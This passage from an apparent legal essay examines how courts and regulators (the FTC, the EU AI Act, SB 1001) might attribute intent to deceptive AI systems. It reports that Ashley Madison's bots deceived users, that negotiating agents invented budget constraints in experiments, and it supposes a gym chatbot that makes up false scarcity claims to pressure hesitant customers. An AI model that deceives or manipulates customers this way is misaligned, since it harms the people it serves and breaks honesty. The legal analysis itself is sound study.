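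The company's executives measured the bots' success, like the clinic manager who reviewed ELIZA's conversations every Friday. The FTC's complaint doesn't discuss this, but Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* published figures from a leaked 2012 email thread between the parent company's chief operating officer and its chief executive. After the company switched the bots off in Canada in early 2011, its revenue and the share of guests who became paying customers both fell. When it switched them on again 14 months later, monthly revenue rose from about $60,000 to $110,500. Other things may have changed in that time, so the figures don't prove that the bots caused the whole increase. Fortune (2016) reports that the journalist Annalee Newitz uncovered internal documents linking 80% of first purchases to men trying to reach a bot.

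The FTC's charge didn't depend on intent. Under the FTC Act, misrepresenting a material fact is enough. The complaint's count about profiles alleges that the owners falsely or misleadingly represented the messages as coming from real women, and it doesn't mention intent. The FTC's announcement of the case (2016) did describe the profiles as "designed to convert" users into paid members.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) made ruby Corp. and two subsidiaries jointly liable for $8.75 million. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and had to pay the FTC only $828,500 at once, with most of the rest suspended. The judgment also settled charges about data security, so the $8.75 million wasn't for the fake profiles alone. The order forbids the companies from misleading US users about such profiles, but doesn't forbid the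 profiles themselves.

### Objective or effect in the EU's AI Act

Without leaked emails, it can be hard to prove what a company wanted its program to do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reduces the need for such proof. Article 5(1)(a) bans companies from marketing or using an AI system if:

1. the system uses techniques that are subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive;
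2. the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. this leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

Because "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, a company can meet the second condition through what its system does, even if it never meant to distort anyone's choices. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

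The word "purposefully" brings intention back into the first condition. If a model finds a deceptive tactic that nobody wanted, it is debatable whose purpose counts. One answer is that the tactic only needs to have the *function* of misleading, as some orchids' flowers do, and that training can supply this function. A stricter reading would require a person's purpose, so someone would have to prove that the company meant to use a deceptive technique, though not that it meant to cause harm.

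The ban also does little for the person who was misled. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, points out that the Act largely leaves liability to existing law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but later withdrew it.

### Treating a system's conduct as intentional

In the same 2026 article, Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat some AI systems' conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They argue that the law has never depended on finding out what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a real offer. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, sometimes by combining what several employees knew.

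A court would weigh five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means, beyond what people had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing an objective and adapted to obstacles
- whether its design predictably led people to rely on it
- whether its behaviour is too opaque for anyone to explain
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the users were

Gervais and Nay set no weights or threshold, and the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. They would keep responsibility with people and companies, and they oppose making AI systems legal persons or attributing criminal intent to them.

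Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents to show that systems can behave in ways nobody specified. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay call such misrepresentation a "predictable byproduct" of this kind of bargaining, but they don't report how often it happened. They left the design, execution and first evaluation largely to an AI coding tool, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often deployed systems would do the same.

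Their main legal example is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own expression and that its output was protected speech. At an early stage, before anyone had to prove the allegations, the court rejected the defendants' attempt to reduce the case to one about speech. It didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

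But the claim was that the defendants had designed and released a product foreseeably dangerous to vulnerable users, without adequate safeguards, so the suit didn't depend on the chatbot's intentions either. Gervais and Nay concede that rulings like this one do not, strictly speaking, adopt a framework based on intentionality. The case fits Ayres and Balkin's proposal at least as well.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a person, they would instead ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. They argue that the law demands proof of a person's state of mind mainly to protect freedom, since people who fear being punished for honest mistakes may stop speaking. This reason doesn't apply to a program, because it doesn't fear lawsuits. They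 add that replacing an employee with a program shouldn't reduce the care a company owes its customers.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of people who think that AI lacks intentions and so always trace responsibility to a human. But the two proposals are closer than this suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would also have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They differ mainly over when a court should attribute intent, which for Ayres and Balkin depends on what was foreseeable and for Gervais and Nay depends partly on how the system behaved.

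### One false claim from two bots

Suppose a gym's website has a chatbot called Anna, which falsely tells customers that only two places are left at the current price. In one version, Anna is an ELIZA-style script that prints this claim whenever a customer types "price". In the other, Anna is a language model instructed to sell memberships, and it starts making the claim to customers who hesitate, although nobody suggested it.

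If the gym's owner wrote the sentence in the script to sell memberships, and named the bot Anna so that customers would think an employee had checked, SB 1001 covers the case. If the owner bought a ready-made script and never read it, the owner didn't intend to deceive anyone and SB 1001 doesn't apply. The FTC's approach would still cover the case, because the gym gave customers false information that mattered to their decision. Ayres and Balkin could reach the same result by asking whether a reasonable owner would have read the script.

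The AI Act probably wouldn't apply to the script, since the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Gervais and Nay's factors would give a court little reason to treat the script's conduct as intentional, because the script didn't make choices or adapt, and anyone can read it. Only its human name, which encourages customers to rely on it, supports treating its conduct as intentional.

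SB 1001 has a larger gap with the language model. The owner may have wanted customers to think that Anna was human but did not knowingly deceive them about the number of places. That would arguably change if the owner read the conversations, saw that customers were buying memberships because of the claim, and left the bot running. The law could therefore give owners a reason not to read the conversations. In criminal cases, as Gervais and Nay explain, courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge, but it is less clear that this would help under SB 1001.

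The AI Act covers language models, but an unwanted gym membership is unlikely to count as significant harm. If Anna sold loans that customers couldn't afford, the harm might be significant, and the dispute would then be about whether the tactic was purposeful.

Under Ayres and Balkin's standard, the gym could say that nobody could have foreseen the tactic. This excuse gets weaker as researchers find more models that mislead people without being told to. But if the tactic really was new, and the gym had tested the bot carefully, a standard of reasonable care would leave the customer with the loss.

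Gervais and Nay's approach could help that customer. The tactic came from the model, and perhaps nobody can explain why. The model used it only on hesitant customers, which looks like adapting to an obstacle. A court could attribute an intentional misrepresentation to the gym even though no employee made one, much as the law generally holds employers responsible for what their salespeople tell customers on the job. But the gym couldn't know beforehand how a judge would weigh the factors, and two judges who agreed on everything the model did could still disagree about whether the misrepresentation was intentional.

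### Attributing intent without finding a goal

A court could rule against the gym without finding that Anna has goals. The FTC's charge against Ashley Madison was about what companies told their customers. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would apply to the script as well as to the language model, even though the script doesn't respond to whether anyone buys a membership. Gervais and Nay say that their factors don't establish intent "metaphysically", and some of the factors have no bearing on goals. A sealed lottery machine is opaque and a toy has vulnerable users, but neither fact is evidence that the object wants anything. Gervais and Nay also set aside Searle's point that a program's purposes are borrowed, because the law routinely attributes borrowed intentions to corporations.

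The law can also decline to attribute intent to something even when there is a good case that it has a goal. Animals pursue food and adapt to obstacles, but Gervais and Nay note that courts generally don't attribute intent to an animal that injures someone. Courts instead hold the owner liable, for example if the owner knew the animal was dangerous.

The persistence factor is different because a court would need the kind of evidence that distinguished program B from ELIZA. In another experiment, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a small web server, then obstructed it with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent almost never repeated a failed command unchanged, and it never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. This is fairly good evidence that the running agent had a goal in the feedback sense, though people had given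 it that goal. A court could accept this evidence and still find that the company using the agent had done nothing wrong.
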